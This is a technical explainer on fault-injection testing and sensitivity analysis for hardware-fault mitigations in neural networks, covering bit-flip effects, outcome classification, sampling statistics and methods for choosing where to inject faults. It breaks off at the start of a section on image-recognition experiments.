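# Fault injection and sensitivity analysis for testing risk mitigations in neural networks

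## What a fault-injection test is and what it compares

Fault injection tests a computer system by deliberately causing the kinds of faults it should withstand. An engineer flips a bit in memory, corrupts the result of a calculation or feeds in a damaged input, then records how the system responds. The method suits protections that are idle most of the time, such as memory that corrects its own errors or a monitor that stops a machine when a reading looks wrong. Such a protection may run for years without encountering the event it was designed for, so a long record of uneventful operation is poor evidence that it works. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) describe faults as the specific inputs of a fault-tolerance mechanism, so a test of the mechanism has to supply some.

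A mitigation is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure. In a neural network, it may be a circuit, code that clips implausible values, or training to refuse dangerous requests.

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The network computes the intermediate results, called activations, anew for every input. An image classifier ends with a score for each class and picks the highest, while a language model ends with a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The hardware stores and processes all these numbers as bits, which a physical fault can change. A corrupted activation usually disappears after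 the run that produced it, but a corrupted weight affects every input until someone reloads the model.

### From fault to failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish faults, errors and failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a flipped bit in a stored weight. An error is the wrong internal value that results, such as an activation of 900 where the correct calculation gives 0.9. A failure is wrong behaviour that reaches whoever or whatever relies on the system, such as a classifier labelling a stop sign as a speed limit. The failure of a component is also a fault for the larger system around it. If a car's camera network misses a pedestrian, the network has failed, but for the car the miss is a fault that the radar or the driver may still compensate for.

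Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The system may contain redundancy, intentional or not, or it may overwrite the wrong value before using it. Neural networks have plenty of both. A common activation function replaces every negative sum with zero, so an error that turns −2 into −2,000 disappears at that step. A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so the scores can change considerably without affecting the answer.

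Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens once, such as when a particle hits a chip or the voltage fluctuates and a bit changes. The bit may stay wrong for a long time if nothing rewrites it, but the hardware is undamaged. A permanent fault is a physical defect from manufacture or wear that can corrupt every calculation that passes through the damaged part. Engineers often model it as a "stuck-at" fault, a point in a circuit that stays at 0 or 1 regardless of its input. Permanent faults matter in practice. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, much more than cosmic rays cause, and notes that a device may start to fail computational checks only after months of use.

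### Four outcomes

After injecting a fault, the tester compares the result with that of a clean run, which uses the same system and input but has no fault. The fault is masked if the output is unchanged. If the program crashes, hangs or stops with an error message, the outcome is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). If the program finishes normally but gives a wrong result without warning, the outcome is silent data corruption (SDC). An SDC that changes the system's decision, such as the predicted class, is a critical SDC.

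Sorting the runs by outcome is mechanical once someone has set the rules. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted a run as hung if it took more than twice as long as the clean run. If a run did not hang and the hardware raised no exception, they compared the output memory bit by bit. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a finer division for completed runs of an image classifier: no difference from the clean run, a difference only in the scores, or a different class.

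Studies classify outcomes by different rules, though, so the same SDC rate can describe quite different systems. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, count a change of even one token in a language model's output as an SDC, so a harmless synonym counts the same as a wrong dose. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) counts an image only if the network classified it correctly without the fault and wrongly with it, which excludes the network's ordinary mistakes. It also classifies runs that produce infinity or "not a number" as DUE, on the grounds that a real system can easily watch for such values.

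A DUE is usually less harmful than an unnoticed wrong answer because someone knows it has happened. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), an experiment with electromagnetic pulses on a small neural-network device, treats hangs as less of a problem than wrong answers for this reason. This assumes that the halt is handled safely. A data centre can restart the job, but a car at speed needs a second system ready to take over.

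### Why the position of a bit matters

Computers store most network values in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. The standard 32-bit version has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits f. For ordinary values the stored number is

(−1)^s × 1.f × 2^(e − 127).

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^(−1), so e is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and all the fraction bits are zero. One flipped bit can then do any of the following:

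| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10^−8 |

The highest exponent bit is worth 128 in e, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^128. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most trained weights, has a 0 in that position. One such flip can make a single term in a sum far larger than all the others, though a value from 1 up to 2 becomes infinity or "not a number" instead. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) states that flipping exponent bit j, counted from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^j), while the error from damage to the fraction stays bounded. Flipping a single fraction bit changes the value by at most half, as *RangeGuard* (2026) shows for BF16, a 16-bit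 format common in machine learning.

BF16 keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format and cuts the fraction to seven bits. A randomly chosen bit is therefore an exponent bit half the time in BF16 and a quarter of the time in the 32-bit format, so a test that picks bits uniformly will make BF16 look more fragile. Real hardware faults may not affect all bits equally. When Tung and colleagues simulated circuit faults, exponent bits flipped least often.

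The usual defence for stored numbers is an error-correcting code, or ECC. The memory computes a few extra check bits when it writes data, then recomputes them when it reads the data back. A mismatch shows that the data or check bits have changed, and if only one bit has flipped, the pattern of the mismatch identifies it so the memory can flip it back. A common arrangement adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which can correct any one flip and detect, but not correct, any two. Three or more flips can go undetected. ECC also covers only data in protected memory. If a fault in the arithmetic circuits produces a wrong number, the memory stores that number with valid check bits.

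ECC shows why the outcome classes need to be counted separately. Neutron-beam tests in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) showed that ECC greatly reduced the silent corruptions that did not change the network's answer, but did not reduce the critical ones at the same rate. Earlier work cited in that paper found more DUEs with ECC switched on. Judging ECC only by the total number of silent corruptions would therefore overstate its value as a safety measure for these networks.

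### The steps of a test

An injection campaign is a planned series of runs, each with one or more deliberate faults. It starts with a fault model, which is an assumption about which faults occur, where, how often and for how long. The usual model for neural networks is one random, independent bit flip per run, and *TreeFI* (2026), a method for choosing which faults to inject, adopts it as common practice. This single-bit model is convenient but may be wrong for some hardware, since Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions in their simulated graphics processor (GPU).

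A poor fault model is a more serious problem than a poor measurement, because extra testing cannot correct it. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two ways a mitigation can fail. A mistake in its design or code may make it fail on the faults its designers had in mind, or it may handle those faults correctly but meet different ones in operation. Injection is good at exposing mistakes in design or code. It can expose a mismatch between the expected and actual faults only if the tester's fault model is more realistic than the designer's, and the same people often write both.

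The tester next does a clean run, with no faults injected, to get the reference answer. A language model that picks its words partly at random needs a fixed random seed or the randomness turned off, because otherwise two fault-free runs will differ. In the 2021 study of convolutional networks, the numbers of infinities and invalid values also differed slightly between CPUs and GPUs, and between batch sizes. The tester has to hold all such settings constant.

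Then the tester repeats the run with the fault in place. In the 2025 accelerator study, each image got one clean pass and then a series of passes, each with a fault at a random clock cycle in a random storage element of the simulated chip. Finally, the tester classifies the outcome and repeats the process, typically thousands of times, depending on how precise the estimate needs to be. Arlat and colleagues reduce the design to four sets: the faults, the activity of the system while they are present, the readouts collected and the measures computed from them. Activity is easy to neglect, but a fault tests nothing if the chosen inputs never exercise the part of the system it is in. Arlat and colleagues set such runs aside when they want to know how well a mitigation handles actual errors, because counting them as successes would overstate its effectiveness.

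### Four conditions

Comparing a faulty run with a clean one measures how much harm the fault does. To measure how well a mitigation works, a tester needs four conditions: with and without the fault, each with and without the mitigation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier labels 10,000 images under each condition and the tester counts the correct labels.

| | No mitigation | With mitigation |
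|---|---|---|
| No fault | 9,000 | 8,870 |
| One fault in every run | 8,100 | 8,850 |

On the bottom row alone the mitigation looks excellent. The fault cost 900 correct answers and the mitigation brought back 750 of them. The top row tells a less happy story, because on healthy hardware the mitigation loses 130 answers that the plain network gets right. It gains 750 when there is a fault and loses 130 when there is not, so in terms of correct answers it breaks even only if about 15% of all runs contain a fault. No working computer is that bad. (If the mistakes that faults cause are much more dangerous than ordinary ones, the balance moves in the mitigation's favour, but then the tester should count dangerous mistakes instead of correct answers.)

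The fault-free condition with the mitigation on also helps to explain the remaining losses. Under fault, the protected network gets 8,850 right, 150 fewer than the original 9,000. The mitigation itself causes 130 of those losses and the fault only 20, so catching more faults would not recover the 130.

A protection can do harm even when there is no fault. Range restriction, which forces activations back into the range seen in earlier clean runs, will sometimes clip a legitimate but unusual value. A detector can also raise a false alarm. Avižienis and colleagues list false alarms and missed failures as the two ways a detecting mechanism can go wrong. For example, a checksum on matrix multiplication adds up the result in two different ways and compares the totals, which differ slightly even on perfect hardware because floating-point arithmetic rounds. A tolerance that is too tight causes false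 alarms in healthy runs, while one that is too loose misses real faults. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) therefore works out an empirical bound on false positives for one such check in BF16, and sets the criterion for success before the data are collected.

A mitigation also adds computation to every run, whether or not a fault occurs. Tung and colleagues put the total at twice the original computation for detecting faults by running everything twice and comparing the results, and at three times for correcting them by running everything three times and taking a vote.

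### Where to inject

A tester can introduce a fault at any of several levels, from the network's own numbers down to the silicon.

At the software level, a program changes weights or activations directly while the network runs. PyTorchFI, for example, attaches to the PyTorch framework and flips bits as values pass from layer to layer. This approach is fast, takes few resources, and lets the tester choose exactly which layer or bit to hit. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues (2021), in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment*, credit it with making large networks testable at all. However, it leaves out any effect the hardware would have had on the fault before the fault reached the weight or activation.

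One level down, the tester corrupts the machine instructions that the processor executes. Chai and colleagues used NVBitFI, a tool that intercepts a program on a real GPU and flips a bit in a register that an instruction is about to use. Registers hold memory addresses and loop counters as well as network values, so a flip can crash the program, which seldom happens in software-level tests.

A circuit-level simulator reproduces the chip itself, down to registers or single logic gates. This detail makes simulation slow. Ruospo and colleagues cite a seven-layer network that needed about 25 minutes to process one input, and Tung and colleagues' campaign took over three million simulator hours on small test programs. Circuit-level simulation also requires the chip's design, which makers of current GPUs rarely publish.

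The last level is the physical device, where researchers cause real faults by putting a working chip in a neutron beam or firing electromagnetic pulses at it. Ruospo and colleagues rate radiation tests as the most precise and most costly of the approaches they compare. The weakness is that testers can't choose which transistor a neutron will hit or exactly when. Physical tests can still reveal problems that a tester would not have thought to simulate. In the pulse experiments on the Intel device, a loaded model was vulnerable while idle between inputs, so checking the weights once at loading is not enough.

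Results from one level do not automatically carry over to another. *Calibrating the Checksum*, which injects faults in software, treats this as a limit on the scope of its results.

### Where the two methods come from

Planting known problems to see how many get noticed is an older practice than modern neural networks. Operators of SAGE, the American air-defence system of the Cold War, watched radar screens for hours waiting for very rare events, and the system showed them artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance. In 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same with software by secretly putting errors into a program and seeing how many its author finds. Harlan Mills at IBM developed this into a way of estimating how many errors remain. If testers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 20 genuine ones, they have presumably found about four-fifths of the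 genuine ones too, which leaves about five. The estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Weinberg conceded that it is easier to fake an aircraft on a radar screen than a realistic bug, and fault injection has the same difficulty in making its fault models realistic.

Hardware engineers began injecting faults in the 1970s, at first by shorting connections on circuit boards. By 1990 they had a method, which Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) used in *Fault injection for dependability validation* to inject physical faults into prototypes and check their fault-tolerance mechanisms. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveyed the tools of the decade, including one that forced false signals onto the pins of chips in a computerised railway control system. It also noted that injection does not yield a system's mean time between failures,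 which is still true. Because the experiment supplies the fault, it can estimate how often a protection works *given* a fault, known as coverage, but not how often faults occur. Arlat and colleagues combined their measured coverage with separate fault rates to evaluate the whole system.

Sensitivity analysis came from mathematical modelling. It measures how much an output changes when someone changes an input, a parameter or an assumption, and so ranks these by their effect. Alippi, Piuri and Sami published a study of neural networks' sensitivity to errors in 1995. Arlat and colleagues alternated between sensitivity analysis and fault injection. They first built a mathematical model of a distributed computer system called Delta-4 and varied its parameters to see which ones most affected the predicted dependability. They then used fault-injection experiments to estimate those parameters, and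 refined the model based on the results.

That division of labour also suits neural networks. A network may have billions of weights, and ranking them by sensitivity helps testers decide where to inject faults and engineers decide which weights to protect. The ranking does not show that the protection works. A good range limit may prevent a fault in a highly ranked weight from doing harm. A mitigation test should also include low-ranked weights, because many sensitivity measures describe the effects of small changes, whereas flipping a weight's highest exponent bit can change it from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38 and do great damage.

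## How sensitivity is calculated and how many faults must be tried

The cheapest way to rank weights is by gradient, the slope of the network's output with respect to a single weight. Training software computes the gradients of all the weights in one backward pass through the network, so the ranking needs no injections. For a small change,

change in output ≈ gradient × change in weight.

Suppose a classifier's top class leads the runner-up by 3, and a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.2 on that lead. If the highest fraction bit flips, the weight becomes 0.75 and the lead grows by about 0.05. If the sign flips, the weight drops by 1 and the lead shrinks by about 0.2. Both estimates are reasonable. If the highest exponent bit flips, the weight becomes 1.7 × 10^38 and the formula gives a change of 3.4 × 10^37. This estimate is worthless because the gradient at 0.5 can't be used to predict how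 the network behaves at such a large weight.

The estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the weight multiplies a negative input and feeds a neuron (one of the sums in a layer, together with its activation function) that outputs 2. The flip makes the sum an enormous negative number, which the activation function turns into zero. The network loses one neuron's contribution, which it may well survive. A neuron whose sum is −1 outputs zero, and a small change to any of its weights leaves the output at zero, so all its weights have a gradient of zero on this input. But if the input to one of these weights is positive, the same exponent flip raises the output to something like 10^37. Ranking by gradient puts this weight at the bottom, although it is one of the most dangerous in the network.

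Gradients can still reduce the work if a search handles the neurons they don't rule out. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) adds 10,000 to a neuron's output, or subtracts it, and takes the gradient at the altered output instead of the original. It skips the neuron if the gradient is zero on nearly all inputs. Otherwise it searches for the smallest change in the neuron's output that makes the network pick another class. In the paper's toy example, this threshold is −5.39, so a fault changes the class if it lowers the output by more than 5.39 and is harmless otherwise. Once the thresholds are known, checking whether a bit flip changes the class takes one subtraction and one comparison.

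Finding the thresholds took about nine runs of the network per neuron, compared with 32 for flipping every bit in turn. The method's results matched those of actual injections at least 99.9% of the time on six small image classifiers, even for images not used in the analysis. The method assumes that only one neuron's output is wrong in each run, but a corrupted weight in a convolutional layer changes many outputs at once because the layer applies the same weights across the whole image.

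### Models of the average error

Analytical models of soft errors (transient bit flips) replace injection with probability theory. As *From Arithmetic to Logic* points out, earlier models of this kind assumed infinitesimal errors and so had the same blind spot as gradients. Its own derivation starts from the flip itself. Each stored bit flips independently with probability p, and the result is the expected squared error in one neuron's sum. For inputs x_i and weights w_i stored as B-bit integers, it is

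p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σx_i² + p² × (Σx_i(1 + 2w_i))².

The first term comes from summing the squares of the bits' place values (1 + 4 + 16 and so on). The second term is a systematic drift, which is negligible when p is small because it contains p².

The middle factor is 21,845 for 8-bit weights and 85 for 4-bit weights, but this doesn't make 4-bit weights more robust, because the formula counts in integer steps. If both formats cover the same range of real values, a 4-bit step is about 18 times as large as an 8-bit one. Squared, that ratio more than offsets the smaller middle factor. By this calculation, integer weights are robust mainly because they have no exponent, and the number of bits matters much less.

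For floating-point weights, the expected squared error can be far from the error in a typical run. Suppose the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 flips with a probability of one in a billion. The flip changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10^38, so that one bit adds 10^−9 × (1.7 × 10^38)², or about 3 × 10^67, to the expected squared error. This average is correct, but in nearly every run the bit doesn't flip and adds no error.

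Averages can mislead for integer weights too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit flipped with a probability of 3 in 10,000. Most trials stayed close to normal, but in 26 the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. A mean over all 500 trials would describe neither group. When the researchers replayed the faults from representative collapses one at a time, they found single flips that could cause the collapse alone.

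Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, do not follow individual flips at all. An early error spreads through thousands of weighted sums, and a sum of many small independent contributions tends towards the bell-shaped normal distribution. They therefore describe the error at later neurons by its spread alone, and divide that by the spread of the healthy activations to get a relative error r. For a classifier with two classes, the chance of keeping the right answer is then

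½ + ½ erf(1/r),

where erf is the error function, a standard curve that rises from 0 to 1. At r = 0.5 the chance is 99.8%, at r = 1 it is 92% and at r = 2 it is 76%. More classes make the network more fragile, because any one of the wrong scores may overtake the right one.

In this model, 8-bit and 16-bit integers have equal error at the same bit error rate. A typical flip does less damage in the 16-bit format, by a factor of √2, but there are twice as many bits to flip. The relative error also stays nearly constant from layer to layer, so Huang and colleagues conclude that depth does not affect fault tolerance. *From Arithmetic to Logic*, however, favours shallow networks. The 2022 model partly reconciles these views, because it combines errors from different layers as the square root of the sum of their squares. An individual error may not grow on its way to the output, but a deeper network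 accumulates more errors. If each layer contributes equally, a network with four times the layers has twice the total error.

Huang and colleagues tested the formula on two ImageNet classifiers. The results supported it when they ran one image 10,000 times. It fitted less well across 10,000 different images, which varied in how close the classifier was to choosing another label, and a curve fitted to four measured points did better. Finding the best 5 layers to protect out of 153 by trying every combination would take about 420 years at their simulation speed. In a smaller test, they found the best three of eight layers by measuring each layer once instead of testing all 56 combinations, which took about 1/560 of the computation. They used integer formats, which limit the damage a flip can do. The normal approximation requires that no single contribution dominates the sum, but a flip in a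 high exponent bit of a floating-point number produces a contribution that does.

### Proofs about the worst case

A different kind of calculation yields a guarantee instead of an average. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, treat each neuron as a component that may crash and send zero, or become "Byzantine" and send any value whatever. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to stay within 0.10 of the correct output and, when healthy, stays within 0.04. If the largest weight into the output is w, the number of neurons that may crash is

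(0.10 − 0.04) / w.

With w = 0.01, any six neurons can crash without breaking the limit, whatever the input. The proof also shows that this bound is the best possible, because a seventh crash can break the limit in the worst case of neurons and input. Random crashes would rarely produce that case.

The guarantee weakens quickly as networks get deeper. Each later layer can multiply the error by K × N × w, where K is the steepest slope of the activation function, N the number of working neurons and w the largest weight. With K = 0.25, N = 100 and w = 0.1, the factor is 2.5, so the worst-case error grows about 9,500-fold over ten layers. In a real network, most of that error would cancel because the weights are both positive and negative, so a bound of this kind is safe to rely on but often too loose to be useful.

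*When Neurons Fail* shows that if nothing limits the values neurons send, a network of any depth cannot tolerate even one Byzantine neuron, because that neuron can always send a value large enough to outweigh the others. ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative inputs to zero, has no upper limit on its output. This is the theoretical argument for range restriction, which limits those values.

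Other proofs concern changes in the weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives the smallest weight change that alters a prediction, and contrasts this with work by Weng and colleagues in 2020, who computed regions around the trained weights within which the prediction provably stays the same. Both are informative about small disturbances such as rounding, but flipping a high exponent bit moves a weight far outside any region one could realistically certify.

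Integer weights make exact proofs possible, because flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight can produce only eight other values. Flipping the sign bit of 85, for example, gives −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that replaces a weight with the range of values it could take after a flip and carries the ranges through the network. If the correct class still scores highest throughout the final ranges, no such flip can change the answer. If the ranges overlap, the result is "unknown", and the program uses an exact but slower solver. It proved most of the ordinary networks in its benchmark safe for given regions of inputs. These networks had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons and did tasks such as reading handwritten digits. For networks of that size, proof is better than sampling because it covers every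 flip, but nobody has such a proof for a language model with billions of weights.

### Safeguards that back each other up

All the methods so far can underestimate the importance of individual safeguards when a system has several layers of protection. For example, suppose a system has two redundant safeguards, A and B, and fails only if both are down. If a tester switches off A while B stays on, or B while A stays on, the system keeps working. The tester might wrongly conclude that neither safeguard matters and remove both, which would cause the system to fail.

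Variance-based sensitivity analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol put into its modern form, avoids this trap by varying everything at once. It divides the variance of the outcome among the inputs and their combinations. The first-order Sobol index of A is the share that A explains without help from any other input:

S_A = Var(E[Y | A]) / Var(Y).

Here Y is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, and E[Y | A] is the average of Y once the state of A is fixed.

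If safeguards A and B are each down independently with probability 0.1, and the system fails only when both are down, it fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Var(Y) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The chance of failure is 0.1 when A is down and zero when A is up. The variance of this chance across A's two states is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009, so S_A = 0.0009/0.0099, or about 0.09. B has the same index. Individually, A and B account for a total of 18% of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the other 82%.

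The interaction's share grows as the safeguards become more reliable. If each is down with probability p, the share is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 98% at p = 0.01. A one-at-a-time test is therefore most likely to miss the importance of the most reliable safeguards. The total index, which adds to S_A every interaction that involves A, is a better way to rank them. It is about 0.91 for each safeguard in the example. A component can be safely ignored only if its total index is close to zero.

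The same reasoning applies to the single-fault assumption in most injection campaigns. Ahmadilivani and colleagues defend it on the grounds that, in circuit testing, tests that catch most single faults also catch most multiple ones. That may be true for a plain circuit, but not for a redundant one, which is designed so that single faults have no effect. A campaign on redundant safeguards has to include runs in which both safeguards fail, and it needs evidence that they fail independently. If a shared power supply takes out both safeguards 2% of the time, the failure probability in the example rises from 1% to about 3%.

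### How many faults to inject

When sensitivity can't be calculated, testers have to inject faults to measure it. They can rarely inject every possible fault, so they usually take a sample. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, and each bit can stick at 0 or at 1, which makes 17,174,144 possible faults. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) injected all of them in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, running 10,000 test images for each fault, which took about 37 days.

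Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues noted in *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009) that published experiments using random samples never stated how much confidence the results deserved. Their remedy was a formula from survey sampling:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p))).

N is the number of possible faults, n the number to inject, e the margin of error and p the probability that a fault causes a failure. The constant t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Since testers are trying to find p, they usually assume it is 0.5, which gives the largest n.

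For a large N the formula reduces to t² p(1 − p)/e², so the number of injections barely depends on the size of the network. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.25/0.01² = 9,604 injections, and the full formula gives 9,599 for ResNet-20's 17 million possible faults. The number is much smaller only when there are few possible faults. For example, a population of 10,000 needs 4,899 injections.

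A margin of one percentage point is fine for a failure probability of 30% but useless for one of 1 in 10,000, because the margin is then a hundred times as large as the probability. In 9,604 injections, the tester would expect about one failure and would have a 38% chance of seeing none. Getting within a tenth of the true value would take about 3.8 million injections if the tester knew roughly what p was, and 9.6 billion if the tester set p to 0.5 in the formula.

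When a campaign produces no failures, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the failure probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n such runs, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. If none of the 9,604 injections caused a failure, they would support a claim that p is below about 1 in 3,200. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 injections with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. These are probabilities per injected fault, not per hour of operation.

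The count n must be the number of independent trials, which is easy to overestimate. Suppose a tester picks 100 faults and runs each on 100 images, for 10,000 runs in total. A flipped exponent bit that corrupts the output for one image will probably corrupt it for most of the others. If the outcome depends mainly on the fault, the effective sample size is about 100, so the 3/n limit is 3%, not 0.03%.

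### Measuring a mitigation on the same faults

To measure a mitigation's effect, the tester should inject the same faults with and without it, using the same inputs. For example, 10,000 faults might cause 400 critical outcomes in the unprotected network and 40 in the protected one, with 10 of those 40 coming from faults that were harmless without the mitigation.

| | Critical with mitigation | Not critical with mitigation | Total |
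|---|---|---|---|
| Critical without it | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Not critical without it | 10 | 9,590 | 9,600 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The mitigation neutralised 370 of the 400 harmful faults, so its coverage is 92.5%. It also made 10 previously harmless faults critical, so critical outcomes fell from 400 to 40, a net reduction of 90%. A report that gives only the coverage leaves out the harm the mitigation did.

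The coverage estimate uses only the 400 harmful faults out of the 10,000 injected. Its 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, a standard choice for proportions, is 89.5% to 94.7%. For the net reduction, an interval that accounts for the pairing is about 86% to 93%. To estimate coverage to within one percentage point, the tester would need about 2,700 harmful faults, or about 67,000 injections at this failure rate.

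Pairing the faults improves precision only slightly here. The critical rate drops by 3.6 points, with a margin of 0.38 if the tester pairs the faults and 0.40 if the two networks get separate random samples. Pairing is useful mainly because it reveals the 10 new failures, which separate totals of 400 and 40 would have hidden. Each deserves individual attention because the protection turned a harmless fault into a dangerous one. The table also omits faults in the mitigation's own code, stored limits or circuits, which have no counterpart in the unprotected network. The tester has to inject these faults separately and add them to the harm side.

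### Spending injections where they matter

Random sampling mostly injects faults that almost never have any effect. Stratified sampling divides the faults into groups, samples each group separately and weights each group's result by its share of all faults. Suppose 1% of faults cause a failure half the time and the rest never do, for an overall failure rate of 0.5%. A random sample of 10,000 faults estimates that rate with a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. If the tester instead takes 5,000 from each group, the risky group's weighted margin is only 0.014 points. The other group yields no failures, but by the 3/n rule its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the faults that look safe, which matters a great deal if the aim is to rule out rare disasters.

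In neural networks, the natural groups are layers and bit positions. Ruospo and colleagues showed in 2023 that a sample from the whole network cannot replace sampling by group, because the formula assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, and that likelihood varies widely across layers and bits. A network-wide sample can estimate the overall failure rate, but only 27 of its 16,625 faults fell in the first layer of ResNet-20, far too few to judge that layer. The study compared four sampling schemes, each designed for a one-percentage-point margin of error at 99% confidence, with the results of an exhaustive campaign.

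| Sampling scheme on ResNet-20 | Faults injected | Average margin per layer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 |
| Each layer separately | 307,650 | 0.19 |
| Each bit position in each layer, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 |
| Each bit position in each layer, p estimated | 207,837 | 0.08 |

The last scheme reduces the number of injections by guessing p before the campaign. For each bit position, it calculates how far a flip moves the network's weights on average, then rescales these distances to between 0 and 0.5 to get p. Low fraction bits get a p near zero, so they need few injections. The scheme used 1.21% of the possible faults on ResNet-20 and 0.55% on MobileNetV2, a larger classifier with 141 million possible faults, and its estimates stayed well within one point of the exhaustive results. However, the formula treats the guessed p as known, so a dangerous bit position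 with a low guessed p would get too few injections to reveal the danger.

*An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up study by Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, estimates the failure probability p during the campaign instead of relying on a fixed guess. A small first batch assumes p = 0.5, and the failure rate found in that batch sets the size of the next. The exhaustive campaigns had put the true rates at 1.16% for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2, with failures absent or very rare at every bit position except the highest exponent bit. For ResNet-20, the iterative method needed about 980 injections for an error margin of 1 percentage point, compared with 16,625 under the fixed formula. It needed 70,000 instead of 1.5 million for a margin of 0.1 points, and 5.3 million instead of 15.6 million for 0.01. The saving at the 1-point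 margin has little practical value because that margin is almost as large as the 1.16% rate being estimated.

The stopping rule can also end a campaign too early, which matters for safety. It computes the margin from the observed failure rate, so if the first batch has no failures, the margin is exactly zero and the campaign stops. For the 0.1-point target, the first batch from a large population is about 1,850 faults. If none causes a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.25% at 99% confidence, more than twice the target margin. Such a campaign needs a separate rule for zero failures.

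*TreeFI*, published in September 2026, adds the value of the number as a further way to divide up the faults. The same bit in the same layer can be harmless in one activation and ruinous in another, because the stored value determines both whether the bit is 0 or 1 and how far a flip moves the number. The method first runs the healthy network and records how often each value occurs. For each bit position in each layer, a regression tree (a procedure that splits a range wherever the quantity of interest changes sharply) cuts the values into at most about 15 intervals in which a flip has a similar numerical effect. Each interval gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the size of the change compared with the largest healthy activation in the layer. The number of injections in an interval is then proportional to

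W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is the interval's share of all values. The square root is largest at r = 0.5, so most injections go to common values whose outcome is hard to predict. The final failure rate is the average of the intervals' measured rates, weighted by W.

TreeFI was checked against an exhaustive campaign of 9.4 million activation faults on ResNet8, a network small enough to allow it. With 34,934 injections and 28 minutes on one GPU, TreeFI came closer to the true rates than the 2023 scheme did with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. Across five networks, the TreeFI setting that used the fewest injections needed on average 45 times fewer than the 2023 scheme for activation faults, and 72 times fewer in the best case. For weights, which vary less, it needed 11 times fewer on average. On larger networks, where no exhaustive result exists, the sampling methods could only be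 compared with each other. Their estimates followed the same trends, and the differences disappeared when TreeFI's weighting was applied to the 2023 scheme's data.

The risk score depends on two settings, and 28 of the 88 combinations the developers tried on ResNet8 missed the one-point target for at least one layer and bit position. The combinations that missed it pushed the scores too sharply towards 0 or 1, which left some intervals with too few injections. A tester could not detect this mistake on a network too large to check exhaustively. TreeFI reduces the number of injections needed to estimate failure rates to within one point, but a tester who wants to show that fewer than 1 fault in 10,000 causes a failure still needs tens of thousands of injections, many of them on values where the score predicts no harm.

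## Software experiments on image-recognition networks

Much of the early fault-injection work on modern neural networks used image classifiers, with self-driving cars in mind. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) ran four classifiers on a simulator they had adapted so that each line of its code represented a part of a neural-network chip. They flipped one bit per run, with 3,000 faults for each latch (a circuit that holds a bit between steps of a calculation). They counted a run as a silent data corruption (SDC) if the network's top choice differed from its top choice in the fault-free run.

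### Which faults do harm

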